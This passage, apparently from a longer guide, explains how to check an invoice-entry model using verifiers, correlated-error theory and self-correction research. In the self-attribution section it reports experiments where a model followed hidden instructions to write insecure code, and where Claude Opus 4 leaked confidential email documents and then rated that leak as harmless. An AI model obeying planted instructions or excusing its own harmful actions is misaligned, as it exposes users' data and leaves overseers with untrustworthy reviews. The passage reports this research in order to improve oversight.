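A gain of 7.7 points isn't worth having at any price. The weekly value of a check is roughly

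value = (errors caught × average cost of an error) − (entries rejected × cost of resolving a rejection) − cost of running the check

In the log above, the average error costs $40. Suppose a person spends $5 worth of time on each rejected entry and always resolves it correctly. Assume also that running the check costs five cents per invoice. The strong check catches 80 errors, which saves $3,200. Resolving its 125 rejections costs $625 and running it costs $50, so the firm's net gain is $2,525 each week. The weak check saves $1,200 and costs $425, for a net gain of $775.

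This calculation assumes that each check catches a typical mix of errors. If all 30 errors that the weak check catches are wrong cost centres, its miss rate, false alarm rate and verifier gain stay the same, but it saves only $150 and loses the firm $275 a week. So the firm should work out a separate miss rate for each line of its log, or at least for the expensive ones.

### Two checks that miss the same errors

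The strong check still lets 20 wrong entries through. The firm might therefore add another check that also misses 20 of the 100 errors when tested alone, and reject an entry if either check rejects it. The number of errors that get past both is

errors missed by both = errors missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

If the checks are independent, the second is as likely to catch an error the first missed as any other error. It misses 20% of the 20 errors the first missed, so four get through. If both checks have trouble with the same blurry scans, the second might miss 70% of those 20 errors. Then 14 get through, and the second check catches only six.

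To tell these situations apart, the firm has to run both checks on the same errors and record which errors each check misses. Testing each check separately isn't enough, because the second check misses 20 errors out of 100 in both situations. When the checks are dependent, 14 of those misses are among the 20 errors that the first check missed, and six are among the other 80.

The same reasoning applies to a worker and its checker. Suppose the checker enters each invoice from scratch and accepts the worker's entry if the two match. It will miss an error by the worker exactly when it makes the same error itself.

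Von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952) works out what it would take to build a dependable computing machine from parts that sometimes fail. Its simplest design feeds the same input to three copies of a machine and takes the majority result. If each copy is wrong with probability *η*, independently of the others, the probability that at least two are wrong is 3*η*² − 2*η*³. If three models each get 10% of the invoices wrong, independently of one another, this is 2.8%, so the firm would have at most 28 wrong entries instead of 100.

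The component that takes the vote can fail too. If it does so with probability *ε*, the chance of a wrong final result is at most

*ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)(3*η*² − 2*η*³)

More copies can't bring the error below *ε* in this design, because every result passes through the component that votes last. If *ε* is one in six or more, the result of a long chain of such votes becomes no more reliable than a coin toss. With a voting component that fails 8% of the time, errors settle at about 10%. The invoice firm can largely avoid this problem by using an ordinary program to compare the entries. If it uses a language model to judge which of three entries is right, *ε* is the model's error rate.

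Von Neumann stated that the formula requires errors to be independent. Without independence, his general upper limit on the error is *ε* + 3*η*, which is more than the error of a single copy, so he could not guarantee that voting helps. In a more elaborate design, which used bundles of thousands of lines instead of three copies, he added components solely to shuffle the lines and keep their errors statistically independent. He warned that without such randomness, errors might be "amplified instead of canceled out". He also admitted that it was unrealistic to assume a component has the same chance of failure whatever its inputs. This matters for invoices because a badly printed bill is harder for every reader, and voting does not cancel the errors when three readers are wrong on the same bills.

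### A test with separately written programs

Software engineers tried to avoid shared errors by having different people write each version of a program. In N-version programming, several programmers or teams separately write programs from the same specification, and the system runs them all and takes the majority output. By the mid-1980s, some real equipment used a version of this idea. Two different programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected if they disagreed by more than a set amount. Swedish railways used two programs around Gothenburg and turned the signals red when the results differed.

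Some proponents went further and suggested testing a program without working out the right answers, by treating a result as correct whenever two versions agreed. One suggested that customers could buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists. All these proposals assumed that separately written programs would rarely fail together.

Knight and Leveson tested that assumption. They gave 27 students at two universities, in Virginia and California, the same specification for the missile-defence program and told them not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been run on several million.

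Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases, and six of them never failed. If the programs' failures had been independent, two or more would have failed together in about 126 of the million cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

The overlap varied widely between pairs. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from California, failed on every one of those cases. Version 20 failed 936 times in total, so if their failures were independent, we would expect about 0.3 shared failures. But versions 6 and 22 failed together only 15 times, close to the 11 we would expect from independent failures. The average for a group is therefore a poor guide to a particular pair, and a firm should measure the overlap for the two checkers it means to use.

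About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in pure mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. More than one programmer also forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Programs that shared a fault did not always fail together. The cosine fault made individual programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but two or more failed together because of it only eight times. The straight-line fault made one program fail 231 times and another only 37 times, although the first failed whenever the second did.

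Knight and Leveson offer two explanations for the number of shared faults. Some parts of a problem may simply be harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Or perhaps people make many different mistakes, but testing and compilers remove the unusual ones and leave the common ones. If the second explanation is right, the invoice firm should expect its errors to become less independent as it improves its process, because once it has fixed the careless slips, a larger share of the remaining errors will be ones that any reader might make.

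The experiment covered only one fairly small program, with versions ranging from 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees. But the most experienced real-time programmer among them also wrote a version with several faults that other versions shared. Proponents of N-version programming criticized the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

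Knight and Leveson conclude only that a system with several versions may be less reliable than a calculation based on independence predicts. They say that adding more versions might still achieve the required reliability, but advise against using the method where lives depend on it until there is more evidence.

Getting that evidence may be impossible for the most critical systems. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, argues that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at the extremely low failure rates such systems need. The invoice firm has 100 errors a week to learn from, so it can measure how often two checkers miss the same misread amount, though not how often they would both miss a fraud that happens once in three years.

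Cost used to be a strong objection to writing several versions of a program. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post, reports that language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are experimenting with multiple versions again. Versions written by models may still share errors.

### An informal test with language models

In the blog post *Double checking reduces hallucinations*, Anand proposes checking one unreliable model with another. He had 11 cheap models sort customer-service messages into categories such as billing and refunds. They were wrong about 14% of the time, but two models were both wrong in only 4% of cases. He suggests accepting the answer when the models agree and sending the message to a person when they disagree.

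His fuller analysis, *Dealing with Hallucinations*, gives results for up to five models and attributes them to mistakes that are "mostly independent". Multiplying the models' error rates tests that explanation, because the product should match the results if the mistakes are independent. The third column below gives the product, using 14.1% for every model.

| Number of models | Reported error | Error if independent | Messages sent to a person |
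|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.1% | 14.1% | 0% |
| 2 | 3.7% | 2.0% | 12.6% |
| 3 | 2.2% | 0.3% | 18.5% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 0.04% | 23.0% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.006% | 28.1% |

The error rate is nearly twice what independence predicts with two models, and almost 40 times as high with four. So the models' mistakes are not mostly independent for this purpose. Anand's practical advice may still be good, because a second model cut the error rate by about three quarters, which many firms would gladly pay for. But a firm that multiplied the error rates to predict the effect of four models would expect four errors in 10,000 messages and get 150.

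A low correlation can do this much damage because errors are rare. Anand reports that correlations between the models are mostly 10% to 30%, which he calls fairly low. If two checkers are each wrong with probability *p* and their errors have correlation *r*, then

chance that both are wrong = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 14.1%, a correlation of only 14% adds 1.7 percentage points to the 2.0% that independence predicts, which gives Anand's 3.7%.

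The test is informal, and some of its figures are hard to reconcile. If two models are each wrong on 14.1% of the messages and both wrong on 3.7%, exactly one is wrong on 20.8%, so they must disagree on at least that many. Anand reports disagreement on only 12.6%. The figures would fit if the paired models were better than average and erred about 10% of the time. Independent errors would then coincide on 1% of the messages instead of 2%, so the real departure from independence would be larger than it appears. Anand also dropped one consistently bad model, which is sensible but makes the remaining combinations look better.

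Labelling mistakes in the dataset could explain some of the overlap. If a message is labelled with the wrong category, every model that classifies it correctly is marked wrong, so the models appear to fail together. The invoice firm could make the same mistake if it tested its checkers against last year's accounts without first correcting them. Still, wrong labels are unlikely to explain all of the overlap, since other tests have found shared errors too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored lower than the best single model, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports more overlap between the errors of more accurate models.

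### Whether every check must approve

A firm with two checks also has to decide what to do when they disagree. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) analyses this choice for organisations that accept or reject projects. In what Sah and Stiglitz call a hierarchy, both reviewers must approve a project. In a polyarchy, either reviewer can approve it, so a project that one rejects can still go to the other. A market works somewhat like a polyarchy, because an inventor whom one company turns down can go to a competitor.

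If each reviewer approves a project with probability *p*, and their judgments are independent, a hierarchy approves it with probability *p*² and a polyarchy with probability *p*(2 − *p*). Since *p*² is smaller when reviewers are fallible, a hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but also rejects more good ones.

For the invoices, suppose that the checks are independent and that each has the strong check's miss rate of 20% and false alarm rate of 5%.

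| Rule | Wrong entries accepted, of 100 | Right entries rejected, of 900 | Share of accepted entries that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 20 | 45 | 97.7% |
| Two checks, both must accept | 4 | 88 | 99.5% |
| Two checks, either may accept | 36 | 2 | 96.1% |
| Two pairs of checks, both members of at least one pair must accept | 8 | 9 | 99.1% |

The arrangement in the last row uses four checks and improves on a single check in both respects. Sah and Stiglitz show that by combining such groups into larger ones, an organisation can get as close to perfect screening as it likes, provided its reviewers do better than chance. Only cost prevents this in their model. It leaves out the difficulty Knight and Leveson found, that further reviewers may keep making the same mistakes.

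The two rules for a pair of checks differ only in how they treat split verdicts. The firm would get about 118 of these a week, 32 on wrong entries and 86 on right ones. Sah and Stiglitz advise comparing the loss from accepting all the split entries with the loss from rejecting them all. If the average error costs $40, accepting the 32 wrong entries would cost $1,280, while rejecting all 118 and having a person resolve them would cost about $590. The firm should therefore require both checks to accept. But if the only errors were $5 cost-centre mistakes, accepting the split entries would cost just $160, and the firm should let either check approve them. It could reasonably use different rules for different kinds of error.

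*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz 1985, a longer version of their 1986 journal article) shows that reviewers who can choose how strict to be should be more lenient when both must approve a project than when either can. The first reviewer knows that someone will look again, and the second knows that the first has already removed many bad projects. Once reviewers adjust, requiring both approvals doesn't necessarily reject more good projects than requiring only one. So the firm can't assume that a person's miss rate will stay the same after it adds another approver. A program with a fixed acceptance threshold won't become more lenient by itself, but the firm may want to change the threshold when it adds a second check.

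Both papers assume that the reviewers' errors are independent. For the invoice firm, whether they are can determine if a second check is worth buying. Suppose the second check catches 80% of errors when tested alone. It examines the 875 entries that the first check accepted, of which 855 are right and 20 are wrong, and it wrongly rejects about 43 of the right ones. If its errors are independent of the first check's, it catches 16 of the wrong entries and saves $640. After paying $294 to resolve the rejections and $44 to run the check, the firm is about $300 better off each week. If the second check instead misses 70% of the errors that the first missed, it catches only six wrong entries and saves $240. Resolving the rejections then costs $244 and running the check still costs $44, so the firm loses about $50 a week.

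## Asking a model to recheck its work in the same conversation

The simplest way to check a model's work is to ask the same model to review it, which requires no second system. Suppose the model has just entered a bill for $1,540 as $1,450. The firm's software adds a message to the conversation asking the model to review its entry and report any problems. Another message then asks it to enter the bill again, using its review. Researchers call this procedure of answer, critique and revision "self-correction".

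To correct a wrong entry, a model must detect that something is wrong, locate the mistake (the amount and not the date, say) and fix it. It can do one of these well and another badly. It can also change a correct entry to a wrong one. This makes revision riskier than a check that only accepts or rejects entries, because the model overwrites the entries it flags and no person reviews them.

People who propose rechecking usually assume that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. This is often true of people, who can spot typing mistakes that they can't reliably avoid.

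### Early gains depended on knowing which answers were wrong

The first experiments with self-correction reported large improvements. Huang, Chen and colleagues repeated several of them in two versions in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). In one, the software compared each answer with the answer key and asked for a revision only when the answer was wrong. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to change its answer. The table shows the share of right answers for two OpenAI models, with up to two rounds of revision.

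| Model and test | First answer | Revised with the answer key | Revised without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The software used the answer key to find the model's wrong answers and had it retry only those, so the score could not fall. The model could have made some of the improvement by guessing. The common-sense questions have five options, so after one wrong answer, two different guesses among the remaining four would find the right one half the time. GPT-3.5 corrected 57% of its wrong answers. The invoice firm would have no answer key, because if it already had the right entries, it would not need the model.

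Without the key, accuracy fell in all four cases. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three quarters of the maths problems, but when it changed one, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct. They also tried three wordings of the request on GPT-4 Turbo, but its maths score still fell, from 91.5% to between 88% and 91%.

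Huang and colleagues also found that some reported gains came from poor instructions for the first answer. In one experiment, a model had to write a sentence using a given list of words, and the request for a critique explained the task better than the original request did. When they reran it, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they put the clearer explanation into the first request, the first answers scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1. A firm can easily make the same mistake, for example by asking whether the amount excludes tax only in the recheck. It should move that question into the original instruction.

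One round of critique and revision takes three calls to the model, and the same money could instead pay for three separate answers to the question. Huang and colleagues had another version of GPT-3.5 answer each maths problem three times and took the majority answer, which raised accuracy from 76.7% to 82.5%.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, found the same two problems, answer keys and weak first prompts, in many of the field's best-known papers. In their view, no major study had shown that prompting alone lets a model improve on its best first answers in general tasks. They think the difficulty is producing reliable feedback, since models can usually correct an answer once they have such feedback.

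### How often a recheck repairs and how often it spoils

Whether revision helps depends on how many errors it repairs and how many right answers it spoils. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right at first, *r* the share of wrong answers that the model repairs, and *s* the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*r* − *as*

and revision helps only while *a* is below *r* ÷ (*r* + *s*). A good worker has few errors to repair and many right answers to spoil, so even a small *s* can do more harm than a large *r* does good.

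Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured both rates in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, using CorrectBench, a set of tests covering common sense, mathematics and programming. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet use chain-of-verification, in which the model writes questions that test its answer, answers them and then revises. It repaired 40.8% of its wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of its right ones. At those rates, revision helps only a worker who is right less than about 84% of the time. The invoice firm's worker is right 90% of the time, so out of 1,000 entries, revision would repair about 41 and spoil about 68, leaving 873 right instead of 900.

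The rates come from hard questions, and the model would probably introduce fewer errors when rechecking simple invoice entries. The firm can only find out by having the model recheck both correct and incorrect entries.

Tie and colleagues are more optimistic overall than Huang and colleagues. Averaged over the models they tested, chain-of-verification improved accuracy on six of seven tests. Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and rewrites its answer, improved it on all six tests where they tried it. Of two other methods, one lowered accuracy on four of seven tests, and the other, designed to use outside tools, lowered it on five of six when used without them.

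The biggest improvement was on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where Self-Refine raised accuracy from 18.6% to 40.7%. GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing would score 25%. The first attempts scored below that, which suggests a problem with the initial instructions or the answer format. The later prompts may have raised accuracy just by fixing that problem.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) measured separately how well models notice their errors and how well they fix them. Li collected three older models' wrong answers to 500 school maths problems, then asked each model whether its solution was correct and, in a separate test, told it to fix any errors.

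| Model | Wrong answers | Noticed | Repaired in one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 82% | 27% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% |

GPT-3.5 had a miss rate of 18% but could repair only about a quarter of its errors. Claude 3 Haiku repaired almost three times as many errors as it noticed, probably because the request to fix the solution made it work through the problem again, and a second attempt sometimes succeeds even when the model hasn't found what was wrong with the first. The two requests also differed in wording, since only the second called the solution the model's own.

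Li tested the models only on wrong answers, so these figures don't measure how often rechecking spoils a right one. A model that called every solution wrong would have noticed 100% of the errors. After three rounds of checking and solving again, GPT-3.5 had corrected 68% of its errors and Claude 3 Haiku 61%, but, as in the early experiments, the models had the advantage of having no right answers to spoil.

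Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, such as misunderstanding the problem, which are harder to correct than arithmetic slips. This is plausible and would matter to a firm that upgrades its model, but the evidence is weak. The strongest model made only 30 errors, so its true repair rate could be anywhere from 6% to 35%, a range that includes the other two models' rates. The models also classified their own errors.

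### Judging work that the model has just produced

When software sends a conversation to a model, it labels each passage as coming from the user or the model. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) presents the same error under each label. A model will usually correct a user who writes that one plus one is three, but it may stop without correcting the same statement when it appears as the model's own reply.

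Tsui tested 14 openly available models without special training in reasoning, and defined their "blind spot" as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error ÷ accuracy after the user's error)

The blind spot averaged 64.5%, so a model that reached the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error would do so only about 28% of the time after making the same error itself. The models evidently had the information needed to correct these errors. Tsui attributes the gap to their training examples, which mostly show polished answers and rarely contain words such as "wait" or "hold on" that introduce a correction. Training one small model further on 5,306 examples rich in such corrections reduced the blind spot by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the wrong answer reduced it by 89% on average, without any training.

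There are two reasons to expect less from "Wait" on invoices than in the test. First, every item in the test contained an error, so a model that doubted everything would have scored well, and the results don't show how many right answers "Wait" would cause a model to change to wrong ones. Second, the errors were planted. When Tsui presented models' own errors as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower limit on the errors that a model could have caught in its own work, but it also suggests that models miss most of their natural errors even when those errors are presented as someone else's.

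Tsui's models were not asked to check anything after their own errors. They just had the chance to carry on. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, studied the more relevant case, in which someone explicitly asks for a judgment. Their paper reports on ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (its list has eleven). A model did a piece of work and rated it from 0 to 10 in one of three settings:

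- in the same reply in which it produced the work;
- in a later reply in the same conversation;
- in a new conversation, where the work appeared in the user's message.

In the main test, models wrote patches (small changes to a program) for real software problems and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The researchers then ran the project's own tests to find out which patches worked. They used a statistic called AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A perfect rater scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

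The AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated the patch in a new conversation, 0.92 in a later reply and 0.89 in the same reply. This means that, given a passing and a failing patch, the model ranked them in the wrong order about 1 time in 100 in a new conversation and about 11 times in 100 when it rated the patch in the reply that wrote it. Ratings rose most for the failing patches, which made them less informative as well as higher. These figures appear to come only from GPT-5's patches, so they are not an average for all the models.

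The effect was also large for dangerous work. In one experiment, the researchers hid comments in a program telling the model to write insecure code, and kept only the patches in which it obeyed. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it judged the patch as its own earlier work. In another experiment, an assistant with access to company email could leak confidential documents. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of the leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 in the conversation where it had leaked the documents. Shifts this large in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

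This is a serious problem for the invoice firm, because a model that has just followed a hidden instruction in a fraudster's bill can't be relied on to recognize that it shouldn't have.

In new conversations, the researchers told the model that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote it, and average ratings generally stayed within half a point. A firm therefore gains little by telling the model to pretend that a colleague did the work. More reasoning didn't reliably fix the problem either. Khullar and colleagues found no consistent effect when they varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned before rating the risk of code.

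In the patch test, Claude Sonnet 4 separated GPT-5's good and bad patches with an AUROC of 0.99 even when the software presented them as Claude's own, so placing work in the model's earlier reply wasn't enough to cause the bias. The bias was strongest when the model had written the work it was judging. This seems to conflict with Tsui's result, but an explicit request to check may overcome the blind spot for planted errors while helping less with a model's own errors. A firm that tests its recheck on someone else's mistakes may therefore greatly overestimate how well it works.

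Not every model showed the bias in every setting. The experiments used short, simple tasks, and Khullar and colleagues don't know how large the bias is in long sessions with an agent. Still, they point out that it is fairly easy to avoid by moving the work to be judged into a new conversation.

### What can make a recheck work

Some tasks are easier to check than to do. One of Kamoi and colleagues' examples is a request to name politicians born in New York. A model's list may contain mistakes, but the model can then check each person's birthplace separately. Another example is a puzzle to make 24 from four given numbers, which is hard to solve but takes only one line of arithmetic to check.

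Invoice work has a few tasks like these. If the model has listed the bills that lack a purchase order number, it can recheck each listed bill for one. This would remove bills listed by mistake, but it would not find bills the model had left out. An ordinary program is better for checking many other explicit requirements, such as whether a total equals the sum of the lines.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, tested another approach on eight open models, using mathematics, science and common-sense questions. The models wrote their reasoning as separate numbered steps. When an answer seemed wrong, the model named the first faulty step. The software then deleted that step and everything after it, and the model continued from there.

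The separate steps made locating errors easier. The models went back far enough to remove the first mistake in 60–80% of cases, compared with 30–45% when the reasoning was continuous text. (The researchers had no certain record of where each first mistake was, so they relied on three other models to judge.) Going back far enough made a successful repair two to four times as likely. In Li's experiment, by contrast, GPT-3.5's repair rate fell from 27% to 15% when it was given its own guess at where the error was. One possible reason is that Li's models were still given the whole faulty solution, while Samanta and colleagues' software had removed the faulty part.

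Samanta and colleagues report gains of 20–40% when an answer key was used to identify the wrong answers. When the models had to judge for themselves, they missed 32% of wrong answers and raised false alarms on 33% of right ones. Revision made 10.9% of the right answers wrong and corrected only 6.2% of the wrong ones. Asking for nine verdicts instead of one did not help. If the software revised only when all nine were negative, false alarms fell to 5%, but the miss rate rose to 65%, and revision still changed a larger share of right answers to wrong than of wrong answers to right.

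The researchers found that most of the damage happened when the model called an answer wrong but could not find a faulty step, or when it used up its attempts without approving a revision. Restoring the first answer in those cases produced a net gain at nearly every round. The invoice firm could adopt a version of this rule by keeping the original entry unless the model can say what is wrong with it, and passing disputed entries to a person.

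A firm can also use the model's confidence. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, answer 7,227 trivia questions and state its confidence. They then showed it each answer, asked whether it was correct, and asked for a second answer. The model rejected 2% of its right answers (false alarms) and approved 68% of its wrong ones (misses). Accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first answers to 79.2% on the second. This fits Huang and colleagues' diagnosis, since the model missed most of its errors but rarely objected to a right answer.

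The model's stated confidence predicted whether its first answer was right with an AUROC of 0.74, meaning that a right answer got a higher confidence than a wrong one about three times in four. This is good enough to decide which entries a person should check first, but not which ones can go unchecked.

The researchers also examined the numbers inside the network just after it had produced an answer. From these they could predict the model's later verdict on the answer, which could itself be wrong, with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.908 for a combination that included its stated confidence and whether the answer was right. The internal numbers were less useful for predicting which revisions of wrong answers would succeed, with an AUROC of only 0.614, although the outward signals did no better than chance. This suggests that a model has some information about its errors that it does not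 report, but a firm that rents its model from a developer usually cannot read these numbers.

Developers can also train a model to check itself. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with three small models in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. Each model produced many solutions to maths problems, and a program marked them against the known answers. The model then judged whether each of its solutions was correct, and received a reward when its verdict matched the program's mark. Each batch contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a model could not get high rewards by approving everything.

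Training the smallest model only to check solutions improved both its checking and its solving, while training it only to solve problems did not make it better at checking its solutions. Across six maths tests, the models trained to check did about as well as those trained to solve (21.7% against 20.2% for the smallest, 38.4% against 38.9% for the largest). The largest model trained to check used only about a quarter as much text to reach its answers as the largest trained to solve.

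Chen and colleagues also tested the models on solutions written by a different model. Training to check raised the smallest model's share of correct verdicts from 46% to 62%. It raised the largest model's share from 64.5% to 69.5%, but training to solve raised it almost as much, to 68.8%. The advantage may therefore shrink as models grow, but three small models from one family are too few to tell. The share of correct verdicts also doesn't show how often the models missed errors. This training requires problems with known answers, and Kamoi and colleagues noted that many earlier attempts to train models for self-correction used more than 100,000 examples.

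### Checking while answering, and checking again afterwards

Developers train reasoning models to write out their working at length before they answer, and this often includes corrections. Tsui found that such models had little or no blind spot. In one comparison, adding "Wait" to the output of DeepSeek-V3, a model without that training, raised its accuracy after planted errors from 57% to 90%. The related reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 91%.

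Tie and colleagues found that asking DeepSeek-V3, which they count as a reasoning model, to recheck its work added little and took more time. They suggest that the model had already done much of the correcting before it answered. If so, the only errors left for the recheck are those that the first round of checking missed. Knight and Leveson suggested that testing has a similar effect on programs.

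The checking inside an answer is also harder to use as a control. Chen and colleagues cite earlier analyses in which much of the apparent checking had little influence on the final answer. A separate request to recheck gives the firm a verdict that it can record and compare with the truth, which a line in the working such as "let me verify the total" does not. The firm can then measure the recheck's miss rate. It should measure this on finished answers from the model it uses, because those contain the errors that the recheck will have to find.

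### What the model's approval is worth

Gemma's results on trivia give a rough idea of what the firm might get, though the rates for invoices could be quite different. If 900 out of 1,000 entries were right, a model with Gemma's rates would approve 882 right entries and 68 wrong ones. An approved entry would have a 92.8% chance of being right, compared with 90% for an unchecked entry. The model would reject 50 entries, of which 32 (64%) would be wrong.

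The rejections are therefore much more informative than the approvals. At the prices used earlier, catching 32 average errors saves the firm $1,280 a week. Resolving the 50 rejections costs $250 and running the check costs $50, which leaves a net saving of $980. Even a check that misses two thirds of the errors can be worth paying for, as long as a person resolves the rejections and the model does not overwrite the entries.

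The person should not rely on the model's account of what went wrong, either. Even a plausible account is a poor basis for the firm's error log. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) compares six leading models' explanations of their errors with their accuracy and confidence in separate sessions, and reports that the explanations may not match.

A same-conversation check makes most sense when mistakes cost little and are easy to reverse, such as a wrong cost centre, and when the firm can state exactly what the model should look for. It is least suitable when the model has read material from outsiders who might want to mislead it, or has already taken a risky action. In those cases the firm should at least ask in a new conversation, so that the model isn't judging an action in the conversation where it took it. This costs somewhat more because the model has to process the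 invoice again, and models still accept many of their own errors in a new conversation. The firm should never release a payment based only on the model's approval in the original conversation.

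## Using a fresh copy of the model or a different model as the checker

A fresh copy of the model in a new conversation doesn't have the worker's reasoning or the self-attribution bias that comes with it, but it has the same weights and so the same habitual mistakes. A different model may not share those mistakes, because its developer may have trained it on other text and corrected other faults. Whether it makes a better checker depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes and how good the second model is at the job.

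### Checks by the same model, its family and other families

Lu and colleagues compared these options using 37 open models, whose weights anyone can download. The models had between 0.5 billion and 72 billion weights and answered questions from nine benchmarks, which covered subjects including school mathematics, Sudoku, science and general knowledge. A checker received a question and an answer, wrote out its reasoning, and then judged the answer "correct" or "incorrect". It did not see the conversation that had produced the answer, so a model checking its own work counted as a fresh copy.

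The main comparison covers 21 of these models from four families. A family is a set of related models of different sizes, such as Qwen3. Verifier gain was smallest when models checked their own answers, slightly larger when they checked answers from other models in their family, and largest when they checked answers from other families. Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models, the strongest in the comparison, gained almost nothing by checking themselves.

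Models that answered more questions correctly were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own model family, though slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Reasoning training made the Qwen models much better at answering questions, but it also made them more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

One likely reason, which Tie and colleagues suggested for rechecks, is that the stronger models had already checked their work while answering. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of answers from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

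Resemblance between solutions also seems to matter. Lu and colleagues used a program to score how similar two models' solutions were in meaning. The more a worker's solutions resembled the checker's own, the more wrong answers the checker accepted, whether the two models came from the same family or different ones.

The averages probably exaggerate the benefit of using a checker from a different family, though. When a strong model checks itself, there are few errors to catch, and those are hard to spot. When it checks other families, the workers include much weaker models that make many obvious errors. Checking helps more when the worker is worse, so some of the extra gain may come from the workers' weakness. The invoice firm already has its worker, so it needs to know which checker is best for that worker.

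The type of task also affected the results. Checking helped most with mathematics, logic puzzles and Sudoku, where testing a finished answer can be much easier than finding it. It helped less with questions of fact, because a checker that doesn't know the fact can't recognise a wrong answer. Processing invoices involves both types of task. A model can check a total by adding up the lines, but to check a cost centre it needs to know what the purchase was for, just as the worker did.

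### How much more often a model accepts its own errors

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, measured a model's leniency towards its own errors separately from the quality of the worker. They tested six open models that can read images, most with 4 to 8 billion weights, on questions about medical images from five datasets. A fresh copy of each model judged that model's answers. On average, the copies accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers. The published averages imply that they also rejected about 19% of the right ones, so they were only slightly better than a check that rejects answers at random.

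Jin and colleagues then had all six models judge every wrong answer without telling them which model had produced it. This gave 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 wrong answers. Because every model judged the same errors, the researchers could adjust for how readily each checker accepted answers in general and how convincing each model's errors were to all the checkers. They reported the remaining effect of a model judging its own error as an odds ratio.

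The odds of acceptance are the number of answers accepted divided by the number rejected. If a checker accepts 60 out of 100 wrong answers from other models, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. An odds ratio of 2.32 raises the odds to about 3.5, so the checker accepts about 78 out of 100 of its own wrong answers. With an odds ratio of 8.53, it accepts about 93. The six models' odds ratios ranged from 2.32 to 8.53, so all of them were more lenient towards their own errors, but none accepted them eight times as often as other models' errors.

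This could be self-preference, a general tendency of model judges to favour their own output whether it is right or wrong. Jin and colleagues tested this on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The models accepted their own right answers more often than other models' right answers, but for wrong answers this gap was on average 7 percentage points larger. Only three of the six models clearly showed this extra leniency towards their own wrong answers, so the average is a poor guide to any one model.

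A further experiment suggests why removing the conversation helps so little. The researchers hid the wrong answer and asked the same model the question again. In 1,503 such cases, the model gave the right answer only 8% of the time. In 76% it repeated the error or gave an answer compatible with it, so most of these were errors the model tends to make even when it can't see its earlier answer.

The 71% figure is probably too high for most office work. In a smaller comparison, five models accepted wrong answers about medical images 22 to 34 percentage points more often than wrong answers about ordinary images. The Jin and Lu studies also both used open models, many of them small, so their figures may not apply to a large commercial model that the firm would rent.

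### Asking the fresh copy a narrower question

Jin and colleagues propose a repair called MirageCheck, which uses only copies of the same model. It applies to answers that a fresh copy has already accepted:

1. Another copy answers the question without seeing the original answer. This gives a rival answer.
2. A copy that cannot see the image turns the difference between the two answers into a neutral question.
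3. A copy that sees the image and this question, but neither answer, writes down what it observes.
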